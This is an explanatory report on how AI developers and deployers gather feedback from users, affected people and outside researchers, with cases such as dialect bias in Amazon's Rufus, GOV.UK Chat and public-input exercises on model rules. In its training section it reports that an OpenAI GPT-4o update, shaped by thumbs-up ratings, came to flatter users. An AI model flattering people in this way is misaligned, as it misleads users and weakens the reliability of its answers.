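# How AI developers and deployers collect and act on feedback from users and third parties

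## What outside feedback is and what it can show

Outside feedback on an AI system is information about its behaviour from people who did not build it: its users, other people affected by its outputs, and researchers who test it independently. Companies and public bodies collect it through rating buttons, surveys, complaint forms, conversation logs and contact points for researchers. They use it to correct individual mistakes, change the product around a model, and train later models.

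Developers and deployers both receive outside feedback. A developer, which EU law calls a provider, builds or trains an AI model or system. A deployer uses an AI system in its own product or work. One organisation can be both, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on its own models, but the two are often separate. The Government Digital Service, a British agency, runs a chatbot that answers the public's questions about tax, benefits and visas using Anthropic's models, according to its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Anthropic is the developer and the agency is the deployer. An affected person is anyone for whom an AI system's outputs or decisions have consequences, whether or not they use the system.

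### One fault from five positions

Several dialects of English, including African American and Singaporean English, allow speakers to leave out the verb "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?" In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, questions about products with and without the verb. Rufus answered wrongly 6 times out of 108 when the verb was included, but failed 25 times out of 36 when it was left out of otherwise identical questions, searching for other products instead of answering.

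A wrong answer about a jacket does little harm. The harm could be greater if a chatbot with the same weakness advised people on benefits and gave claimants who left out the verb the rules for the wrong benefit.

The developer would probably see a good test score. If one question in twenty omitted the verb, and the error rates matched those of Rufus, the overall error rate would be about 9%, compared with 6% if every question included it. A developer who tested only questions in standard English would measure the 6% and miss the problem. This worry is realistic because *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces poor service for dialect speakers partly to training data that over-represents native English speakers from wealthy Western countries.

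A deployer can find some problems in its own conversation logs. During its website pilot, the Government Digital Service noticed that GOV.UK Chat could not confidently answer some questions because of how people phrased them, so some people got no answer. It had the chatbot ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous, and the chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. Missing answers are easy to find in a log, but it takes a reader who knows the rules to tell a confident wrong answer from a right one.

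A user sees only one answer and cannot compare it with what other people got, but knows facts that the developer and deployer don't. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British body that works on tax for poorer people, asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone with a pension of £33,000 would have to repay their winter fuel payment, a state contribution to pensioners' heating costs, and the chatbot answered no. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) explains that repayment depends on total taxable income, not on the pension alone. A pensioner who also receives rent knows about this extra income, which could make the answer wrong, but may not realise that it matters.

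Someone affected by a chatbot's advice to another person sees only the consequence. New York City's chatbot for business owners suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, according to Route Fifty's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A tenant rejected because of that advice would have had no conversation to report and no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved.

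An outside researcher can change one word in a prompt and count the results. Harvey and colleagues used software to turn standard English questions into five other dialects, then typed 720 prompts by hand into Rufus, the assistant in Amazon's app. They could not inspect the model behind Rufus or its instructions, and Amazon had no obligation to answer them. They also had no figures on how many customers write in these dialects. Because software wrote the dialect versions, they caution that they found bias against text in a dialect, which is weaker evidence than bias against its speakers.

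Somebody would have to combine these partial views to repair the benefits chatbot. The researcher's comparison identifies the missing verb, the deployer's logs show how many people it affects, and only the claimants and their families know how the wrong advice harmed them.

### The kinds of feedback

The same fault could reach the developer or deployer in six forms:

- Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down on the benefits answer, a survey score or a comment.
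- Implicit feedback is a judgement that the organisation infers from what the user says or does next. The claimant rephrases the question, say, or gives up and rings the helpline.
- A harm report is an account by a user or affected person of an output or decision that hurt or could hurt someone. A claimant might write that the chatbot's advice led them to miss a deadline and lose six weeks of payments.
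- A flaw report is a documented, reproducible account of a fault, usually from a researcher. It would contain the paired questions, with and without the verb, and the count of wrong answers to each.
- An incident report tells an authority or a shared database about a harmful event. If the event is grave enough that a law or code requires the report, it is a serious incident.
- An appeal asks the deployer to reconsider a particular decision, such as a refused claim. The person who sends it wants a remedy in their own case, whatever happens to the system.

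Implicit feedback is the hardest of these to interpret. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of Google's design guidebook for AI products, points out that a person may interact with a piece of content to dismiss it or out of passing curiosity. A claimant who rephrases a question may have got a wrong answer or may have thought of something else. *Feedback + Control* distinguishes a team that reads feedback for themes from a team that feeds it directly into the model as a signal. Ambiguity matters more in the second case, because a human reader can allow for it, while the training process uses whatever value the team has assigned to the signal.

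Automated monitoring differs from outside feedback because it involves no outsider's judgement, although it may draw on the same logs. Software counts things the organisation chose in advance, such as failed requests, slow responses or changes in the questions coming in. SE-ML's *Collect and Incentivize User Feedback from Deployed Models*, part of a catalogue of engineering practices, argues for having both because users run into edge cases, cultural nuances and subtle faults of quality that system-level monitoring cannot detect. The boundary is not fixed, and some bodies, including the US standards agency NIST, define monitoring broadly enough to include almost any measurement after release.

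In a commissioned audit, the developer or deployer hires the auditor, agrees the scope and can open its internal records. Harvey and colleagues, by contrast, chose their own target and had only the access of an ordinary customer. They could send their findings to Amazon as a flaw report, which a hired auditor would not need to file.

### How developers train and test models

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps. The company trains the model on ideal responses written by people or other models, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes responses to prompts, the company's process scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores, called reward signals,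 cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight on each signal affects the result. Suppose response A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, and response B scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, A wins by 0.80 to 0.66. With equal weights, B wins by 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards the less correct answer. (Real systems need not add scores up so simply.) Ratings from some users can therefore change the model for everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably helped to make it flatter people.

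An offline evaluation tests a model without live users. The developer runs the model on a prepared set of questions and grades the answers, using experts, an answer key or another model. The test is easy to repeat, and because the questions stay the same, the developer can compare one version with the next. But it covers only what somebody thought to include, and usually leaves out the user. The New Daily (2026) reported that in a February 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, chatbots on their own reached the right medical answer almost 95% of the time, while people using the same chatbots did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people without one. Developers have since replaced the models in the study, so the figures may not hold today. The gap still suggests that offline results can overstate how well a model works for its users. The Oxford Internet Institute concluded that such systems,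 like new medicines, should be tested in the real world before anyone deploys them.

In an A/B test, the developer gives a new version to a random group of live users and compares their results with everyone else's. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance comes from the version and not from the kind of people who chose it. OpenAI's measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. These are averages, so harm to a small group may not show up in them. If the old and new versions of the benefits chatbot both fail on questions without a verb, the test also won't reveal that fault, because it only measures differences between the versions.

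### What feedback can change at each stage

| Stage | Feedback available | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Design: the team settles what the system is for | Consultations with future users and affected people; complaints about similar systems | The purpose, the scope, and whether to build it at all |
| Training: the developer shapes the model's behaviour | Ratings of sample responses; feedback on earlier versions | The model itself, through training examples and reward signals |
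| Pre-release testing: the developer and deployer try the system out | Pilot users' questions, surveys and comments; flaw reports from invited testers | Instructions, safeguards, source documents and the launch date; the model, at greater cost |
| Release: a version reaches a few users, then everyone | A/B test results; first ratings and complaints | The speed of the rollout, or a return to the old version |
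| Everyday use: people rely on the system | All six kinds | Individual decisions, instructions and filters straight away; the model at its next update |
| Retirement: the deployer withdraws the system | Late harm reports and appeals; users' accounts of what they relied on | Remedies for past errors, and the design of a replacement |

Late feedback tends to change the system around a model before it changes the model itself. For example, the Government Digital Service was able to add clarifying questions to GOV.UK Chat without retraining anything. A deployer can also switch to another model. But if the fault lies in how the developer trained the model, the deployer can only work around it or pass the report on.

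### The information gap after release

Much of the difficulty lies in that handover. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes an information gap after release that arises because knowledge is spread among organisations. Developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other companies build on) may lack access to data on how people use them. The companies that build products on the models have that data, but privacy rules and fear of competitors can stop them sharing it. Researchers and policymakers need information from both groups but may get none. When a model gives a biased answer, the user has to document the problem, the deployer has to verify and forward the report, and the developer has to analyse it. If any one of them does nothing, the report goes no further. This process is even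 less reliable for open models, because people can download them and run them on their own machines, where the developer can't see how they are used.

Better testing by developers would narrow this gap without closing it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Outsiders also look at different things. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that academics, non-profits and other independent bodies cover bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers do, but that only developers can report with authority on such matters as where their training data came from. For example, the Government Digital Service puts GOV.UK Chat's accuracy at 90% across all topics, while the Low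 Incomes Tax Reform Group found it less reliable in a smaller test of tax questions alone, though Tax Adviser gives no figure. Both can be right, because accuracy on one topic can differ from the average across all topics.

Pratt and Tanjaya also checked what 12 developers had disclosed by November 2024. Most described a channel for feedback. Few described what happened to feedback afterwards or how a person could get redress, and none systematically reported incidents to a third party. Pratt and Tanjaya acknowledge that some developers may do more than they disclose, but outsiders cannot tell. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, found moderate progress in sharing user feedback and much more public data on how people use AI. The public still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. The report also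 found that developers prioritise feedback on security risks over feedback on broader safety concerns, so a developer may have a form for reporting a stolen password but not for reporting bad advice about benefits.

### Three ways feedback fails

People often don't give feedback. The claimant with the wrong advice may not know that it is wrong, and the tenant in New York had no feedback button to click. Most users who could respond don't, and SE-ML warns that people often ignore feedback features that don't prompt them. In the app pilot of GOV.UK Chat, 641 people asked questions, and the Government Digital Service analysed 45 survey responses. It reported that 73% found the chatbot useful (33 of the 45) and 64% were satisfied (29 of the 45). With so few responses, the margin of error from chance alone is about 13 percentage points either side of the 73%.

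The feedback people do give may not be representative. Microsoft's design guideline *Request explicit feedback on selected system outputs* warns of reporting bias, in which users with moderate views stay silent. Dialect speakers whom a chatbot serves badly may stop using it, and so stop rating it. Collecting more ratings from the remaining users makes the average more precise but does not correct for the missing ratings of those who left.

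The third failure is that nobody acts. In late March 2024, journalists at The Markup reported that New York's chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. Days later, the city had decided to keep it online (Offenhartz, *New York City's AI chatbot*, Associated Press, 2024). The mayor, Eric Adams, promised repairs, and a warning to "not use its responses as legal or professional advice" appeared on the site (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, 2024). The fault was public, specific and easy to reproduce, and the city had acknowledged it, but the city did not move to shut the chatbot down until January 2026, under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. He called it "unusable" and said he was ending it to help close a budget gap (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026).

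## Gathering outside views before release

If a housing lawyer had tried New York's chatbot before its launch, they would probably have noticed that it was advising landlords to break the law. Developers and deployers can ask outsiders for feedback at several points before release. They can use early feedback to change almost anything about the system, but people have little to react to at that stage. By the time people can try a working system, much of it is expensive to change.

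### Interviews and workshops

Before building anything, a team can interview the people its system is likely to affect or bring them together in workshops. For a benefits chatbot, these people include claimants, relatives who fill in forms for them, and welfare advisers. Some should be people who would never use a chatbot but would still be affected by it. The team can ask how people get advice now, where it goes wrong and how mistakes affect them. If claimants say they mostly need to know why a payment stopped, which a chatbot without access to their records can't tell them, the team might build something else or decide not to build anything.

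In workshops, participants react to sketches and sample answers, and propose their own. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review of 80 projects, describes a six-step process for designing social robots. The designers interviewed participants, brainstormed with them, and checked the final ideas with the community. That check may take only one more meeting, and it lets people say if the designers misunderstood them.

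Interviews require a few weeks of staff time and payments to participants, but recruitment is usually the harder part. The claimants who struggle most with forms may also have the least time for a workshop, and a team that recruits through charities will miss people who never contact one. Twenty interviews can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is.

### Public input on a model's rules

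The developer of a general-purpose model cannot interview every group the model affects, but two of the developers that write rules for their models' behavior have asked samples of the public what those rules should be.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had 1,002 US adults propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but it left out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. The organisers supplied 21 example statements, and participants generally had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The organisers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and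 proposals that the training method could not implement, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity.

To choose among these statements, the team sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. It scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. Suppose one group has 65% of the voters, and 95% of that group agrees with a statement, but only 40% of the other group does. About 76% of all voters agree, but the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement that 86% of each group agrees with scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have passed.

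*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers that objection, because a large group cannot outvote a smaller one. But it protects only groups that show up in the voting patterns. Disabled people or speakers of a particular dialect get no protection as a group if they are few or vote like everyone else on most statements.

The team set the cut-off so that the public's list would hold 95 distinct ideas, as many as the constitution, the list of principles Anthropic was using to train its Claude models. It then reworded the statements as instructions for choosing between responses, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model applies such instructions to pairs of responses, and its choices supply the reward signal.

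About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other on language and maths questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The team had no direct measure of whether either model followed its rules. Participants had also voted on each statement separately, so they never said which rule should take priority when two conflict.

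This was mostly a research result, but Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to judge responses rather than rules. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, and OpenAI looked for disagreements between people's rankings and the model's. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the rules match people's views because, as OpenAI acknowledges, it had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences.

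The gaps were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn them into proposed rule changes. A model wrote proposals and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants', and separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but the manual method is hard to scale up. Staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, existing product plans and risks the participants had not been asked to consider.

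OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, reproduces one of the adopted changes. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the traits of a person or group. The new one allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, regardless of topic, politician or party. This clarifies the rule more than it changes it. Participants also wanted two larger changes, which OpenAI did not adopt. Many favoured allowing political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of mass political targeting. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards. OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) contains the new political wording and still restricts tailored persuasion and erotica.

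A model may not follow a new rule. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average, but lower on avoiding political manipulation, a part of the rules that the public exercise later addressed. Newer models may do better, but developers still have to test whether they follow the revised rules.

In January 2026 OpenAI released data from the exercise that shows why people preferred some answers to others. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents 986 prompts with about 15,000 criteria for a good answer, which participants rated from −10 to 10 and in many cases wrote themselves. Some criteria conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, a good answer contains no religious commentary under one criterion but includes the relevant Islamic context under another. In a follow-up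 with 982 people, individuals preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The scores matched the group's combined ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons, so the criteria describe the group better than they describe individual members. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that a shorter version of the list leans towards the dominant views.

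Surveys of this kind require little effort from participants and give them no chance to argue. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a substitute for discussion. In the study, 746 people helped divide an AI safety budget between four priorities in three ways: by joining a discussion themselves, by briefing an AI agent that joined it for them, and by giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Most preferred to take part themselves. Agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The other participants in the direct discussion were also AI agents, so the study provides little evidence about how agents compare with a discussion among people.

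A process that seems fair can still favour some participants. In 5,947 discussions with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence on the budget if their instructions told them to write at length, cooperate less or state numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of the four other models. An organiser would need to fix such settings for everyone, or people who know how to instruct an agent will have more influence than others.

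Paying a thousand people to answer questions for an hour is cheap for a large developer. Turning their answers into rules and testing whether a model follows them takes much longer. A deployer without its own model can run a smaller consultation and put the results into its chatbot's instructions.

### Testing by outside experts

Once a working version exists, the team can invite specialists to look for faults. For the benefits chatbot, these might be welfare advisers, a disability specialist and a linguist who knows the dialects that drop "to be". The team gives them access, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and explains what the system is for. It asks them to record the prompt, the system's answer, the correct answer and the possible harm for each fault. Researchers who send unsolicited flaw reports supply similar evidence.

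Experts are useful because they know where to look. Suppose the chatbot gives wrong advice on one question in 100. Someone who asked 50 random questions would have a 61% chance of seeing no error, and would need to ask about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group exposed a weakness directly with its question about the winter fuel payment. But because experts look for weaknesses, the number of faults they find is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter them.

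Outside testers' findings can still change the model if the developer leaves time for more training. A team that invites experts in the week before launch can do little except list the faults. The developer has to pay fees, spend staff time answering questions and checking findings, and accept a delay. The developer picks the testers and sets the scope of their work, so "outside experts tested it" is weak evidence unless the developer states who they were, how long they had, which version they saw and whether they may publish.

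### Opt-in early versions

In an opt-in early release, often called an alpha or beta, volunteers use an unfinished system for their own purposes. The GOV.UK Chat pilots took a similar approach. After withdrawing its GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said it would add an opt-in "alpha" phase.

Volunteers bring tasks that testers would not think of, and they use the system for longer than an expert, who may spend only an afternoon on it. After three weeks, a volunteer can find that a chatbot has not retained what they told it, or that its praise has become tiresome. The team can ask volunteers for a short diary or a weekly call as well as ratings. Because the system has not been released, the team can still redesign the interface or decide not to release it.

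Volunteers may not be representative of future users. If people who write in a particular dialect make up 5% of future users but 1% of volunteers, a trial with 500 people includes about 5 of them instead of 25. A fault that affects one in five of them would then reach about one volunteer, who may not report it. The team can reserve places for groups it expects to miss, though this takes more recruiting. Volunteers also tend to be more forgiving than people who have no choice about using the new version, so their satisfaction scores are likely to be too high. And because volunteers chose the new version, comparing them with other users can't replace an A/B test.

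A wrong answer about benefits harms a volunteer as much as anyone else, so the team needs a warning that volunteers will see, a person they can reach quickly, and a way to switch the system off.

### Public comparison sites

Developers can also test unreleased models on the public without naming the models. The best-known site for this is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors vote for free. Each types a prompt, receives responses from two anonymous models and picks the better one, as Willison explains in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025).

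The site cannot simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because some face harder opponents. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each model a score and treats the gap between two scores as a prediction of how often one will beat the other. On the scale commonly used in chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them. A lead of 100 points raises the leader's chance to 64%, and a lead of 200 raises it to 76%. The site looks for the set of scores that best fits all the votes. Suppose A beats B in 64 votes out of 100, and B beats C in 64 out of 100. If C's score is 1000, B's is 1100 and A's is 1200, so the method predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even though no vote has compared them. Suppose two new models are then added, and D wins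 64% of its votes, all against C, while E wins 50%, all against A. D has won a larger share of its votes, but E's score is 1200 and D's is 1100.

The reliability of the scores depends on the votes and the rules for entering. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that a few developers had tested many versions privately and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

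Choosing the best of many results inflates the score even if the versions are equally good. Suppose ten identical versions all have a true score of 1200, but chance in the voting gives their measured scores a standard deviation of 15 points. On average, the highest of the ten will be about 1223, so a developer that publishes only that one reports a score about 23 points too high.

In a point-by-point reply, Arena objected to a simulation in which private testing added more than 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The objection has merit, since gaining 100 points from ten versions would require a standard deviation of about 65. Arena estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any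 developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for.

New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not real differences in how much Arena's visitors like each version. Arena regards finding the most popular version as the point of a good benchmark. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will fit their models to the site instead of improving them generally, and add that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one the public can use. A developer can still use Arena to learn which of five versions strangers prefer. A deployer choosing a model for benefits advice has more reason to worry, because visitors to the site may well prefer a fluent wrong answer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, arguing that such leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not how well models perform long tasks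 with consequences.

The two sides also disagreed about open models' share of Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Arena replied that open models made up 40.9%. Most of this difference comes from definitions, because Arena also counted open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose makers may keep the training data and code private. Singh and colleagues put those at another 29.7%, which brings their total for open models to 38.6%.

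They also found that training on more Arena data could raise a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a related test. Arena answered that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model to grade the responses, so the result does not carry over to human votes. The result does show that the data helps a model on prompts like the site's, but the size of the gain on Arena itself is unknown.

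Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena was defending its product. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena accepted less, promising to mark retired models and, if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Someone reading a ranking can ask how many versions the developer tried, how many votes came after release, and whether the ranked version is the one on sale.

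### Whether consultation changes anything

Critics say that consultation is often for show, and that organisations announce they have listened but build what they had already planned. There is some evidence for this. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* found that most of the 80 projects it covered collected people's preferences without giving them a share in decisions. Only 8 let participants influence the type of model, the features it used, the goal of its training or its decision thresholds (for example, how high a risk score must be before a claim goes to a fraud investigator). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers Anthropic's exercise and similar experiments funded by OpenAI, concludes that developers have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have adopted them in any meaningful way.

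The figure of 8 in 80 counts projects that allowed a certain kind of influence, not projects in which input changed the design. Participants who were allowed to comment on a threshold did not necessarily change it, and participants could have changed other things, such as the interface or the purpose. The review also dates from 2023 and covers published research, which may differ from commercial practice. Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how often consultation changes a product.

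For a single consultation, a reader can look for a published list of what participants asked for, what the organisation adopted, what it rejected and why. The list should give the old and new wording, so that a reader can tell a change from a clarification. It is more convincing if some of the adopted changes cost the organisation something. The two public-input exercises do fairly well, with different gaps:

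| What to check | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Could participants raise their own topics? | Yes, by writing statements | Only within prompts that OpenAI chose |
| Can outsiders see the input? | Yes, statements and votes | Yes, rankings and criteria |
| Did it explain what it left out? | Yes, through a scoring rule and examples | Yes, with reasons for two rejected proposals |
| Did rules for a released model change? | One principle, later | Yes, including the wording on political content |
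| Did participants check the final text? | No; staff reworded the statements | No, as OpenAI acknowledges |
| Did anyone test the effect on behaviour? | Yes, on a research model | OpenAI reported no such test with the changes |

A developer can consult people in good faith and still reject a proposal that most of them support. OpenAI's participants judged single answers and had no reason to consider the effects of a million tailored political messages, so the company had grounds to overrule them. Outsiders could distinguish that decision from indifference only because OpenAI published its reasons.

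A small deployer can apply the same test to itself in a page or two. After a workshop on the benefits chatbot, it could send each participant the list of requests, with a decision, a reason and a date beside each one, and ask them to point out anything it misunderstood.

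## Collecting ratings and reactions in everyday use

Very few people give feedback on a system once it is in everyday use. A team can make ratings easier to give, infer users' judgements from what they do next, and read a random sample of conversations to check both the ratings and the inferences.

### Designing the request

Many chatbots put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. A five-point scale could separate a clumsy answer from a dangerous one, but it takes users more thought, and two people may score the same answer differently. Microsoft's *Pattern 15A* (2021), part of the company's guidelines for designing AI products, lists both options and leaves the choice to the team, as long as the information means something to the user and can help improve the system. The State of Oregon's *User Feedback* (2026), which sets rules for AI systems that the state builds or configures,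 recommends thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

Simple judgements may also work better when language models do the rating. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how users had reacted to responses from the logs of a large Chinese AI assistant. None of the scales or lists of criteria the researchers tried gave better predictions than a plain yes or no. However, the comparison favoured yes or no because the users' reactions were likes and dislikes.

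A permanent button lets users report a fault as soon as they see it, including a rare one that a survey would have missed. But the team hears only from users who choose to press it. The team can instead request feedback on selected answers. Microsoft suggests this when a team needs feedback on a particular feature or from a particular group, or when constant feedback would be impractical or dangerous. If the team picks the answers at random, it also learns how many people ignored the request. For example, if it asks about 2,000 of 100,000 answers and gets 300 replies, it knows that 85% of its requests went unanswered and can check whether those conversations differed from the others.

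Frequent requests for feedback annoy people, and badly timed ones distort the results. A survey that appears only at the end of a conversation misses everyone who gave up halfway. Anthropic lets its business customers survey their own staff with a card that appears once per person, at a natural break in the work, and takes about 90 seconds to answer. Oregon wants the request to follow every output and to be prominent enough for a reasonably high response rate. A team can use a permanent feedback button to find faults and random requests to estimate how common they are.

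A thumbs-down without a reason is hard to act on. Hong and colleagues used a model to classify the problems in 1,000 responses that users had reacted to badly. About 34% were too long or repetitive, 25% left the task incomplete, and only 11% contained a factual error. A team that treated every thumbs-down as a wrong answer would misread most of them. Under Oregon's rules, a person who presses thumbs-down chooses "wrong", "incomplete", "unsafe", "unclear" or "other", and can then add a description, a screenshot and an email address. The description and the address are optional, so someone in a hurry can skip them. Descriptions also take the team more work, because somebody has to read them.

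The team must also decide whether people rate single answers or whole tasks. A rating of a single answer helps the team locate a problem. But a claimant might get five accurate answers from a benefits chatbot and still not know whether to apply, and only a rating of the whole task would reveal that failure. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes a survey about the whole session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. For benefits advice, even the end of the session is too early to ask, because the claimant finds out weeks later whether the payment arrives. The chatbot's team could ask claimants for permission to text them one question after the decision date.

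The response to a rating affects whether people give another. Google's *Let users give feedback* gives the example of a runner who tells an app that a route was too crowded. It recommends that the app thank the runner and add that it is changing the route, rather than only thank them, because people who can see a benefit are more likely to give feedback again. Oregon says that before continuing to use a system, its owner should be able to promise that a person will see each complaint and that repeated complaints will lead to changes.

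Some people need more help giving feedback than a button provides. In *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 16 people described how they deal with bad answers from chatbots. Several of the five inexperienced users had not known that they could give feedback. Some experienced users knew an answer was wrong but struggled to explain why. The researchers then built an interface with six feedback aids and compared it with ChatGPT in a trial with 20 people, who gave more and better feedback with the aids. The trial was small, and people in a study have more reason to give feedback than people trying to finish their work.

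### Ratings and sentiment in a Google study

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) measured how often Google's programmers rated a chatbot's responses using the thumbs buttons under each one. The chatbot is an internal tool that helps them write and debug code. From more than 10,000 users, the researchers excluded anyone who had made ten requests or fewer, then picked 372 developers at random. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, these developers had about 6,300 conversations with the chatbot and sent it about 36,000 messages. They rated about 200 responses, or 0.6%.

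The researchers then looked for judgements in the messages themselves. A developer who writes "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" is reacting to the previous response without pressing a button. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to rate each message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. They left out the first message of each conversation, about 17% of the total, because it had no response to react to. The model tended to misclassify pasted error messages as complaints, so whenever it labelled a message negative, a second step separated the developer's own words from any error log, and the model rated those words alone.

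About 7% of all turns were negative, 1% positive and 75% neutral. The method therefore found a reaction in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as the buttons did.

To test the labels, Nam and colleagues first compared them with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Only 32 turns had both a rating and a positive or negative label, but the two agreed more often than expected by chance. Two of the researchers then read 50 turns from each category, with the surrounding conversation, and judged whether the developer seemed satisfied. Their judgements matched the software's labels for 85% of negative turns, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones.

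The figure for neutral turns matters most, because there are so many of them. If the software was wrong about a quarter of roughly 27,000 neutral turns, it missed about 6,750 reactions. It labelled about 2,500 turns negative, of which about 2,100 would be real complaints. Nam and colleagues don't report how many of the misread neutral turns were complaints and how many were praise, but the answer makes a large difference:

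| Share of misread neutral turns that were complaints | Complaints missed | Share of all complaints that the software found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 675 | 76% |
| 50% | 3,375 | 38% |
| 90% | 6,075 | 26% |

Negative labels are good for finding complaints to read, but their number is a poor estimate of how many complaints there are. Only about 50 neutral turns were checked, so the error rate of a quarter could be off by 12 percentage points either way. A team that wants to use the method for counting should also have people read a few hundred neutral turns.

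Nam and colleagues also tested whether sentiment in the first four weeks predicted who would still use the chatbot in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back. Developers who stopped had more negative scores on average, but many other things influence whether someone keeps using a tool, and at Google these could include a change of project. Sentiment also doesn't measure whether an answer was right. The researchers acknowledge that a developer may be annoyed by a correct response or pleased with one that contains a subtle error.

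### Other implicit signals

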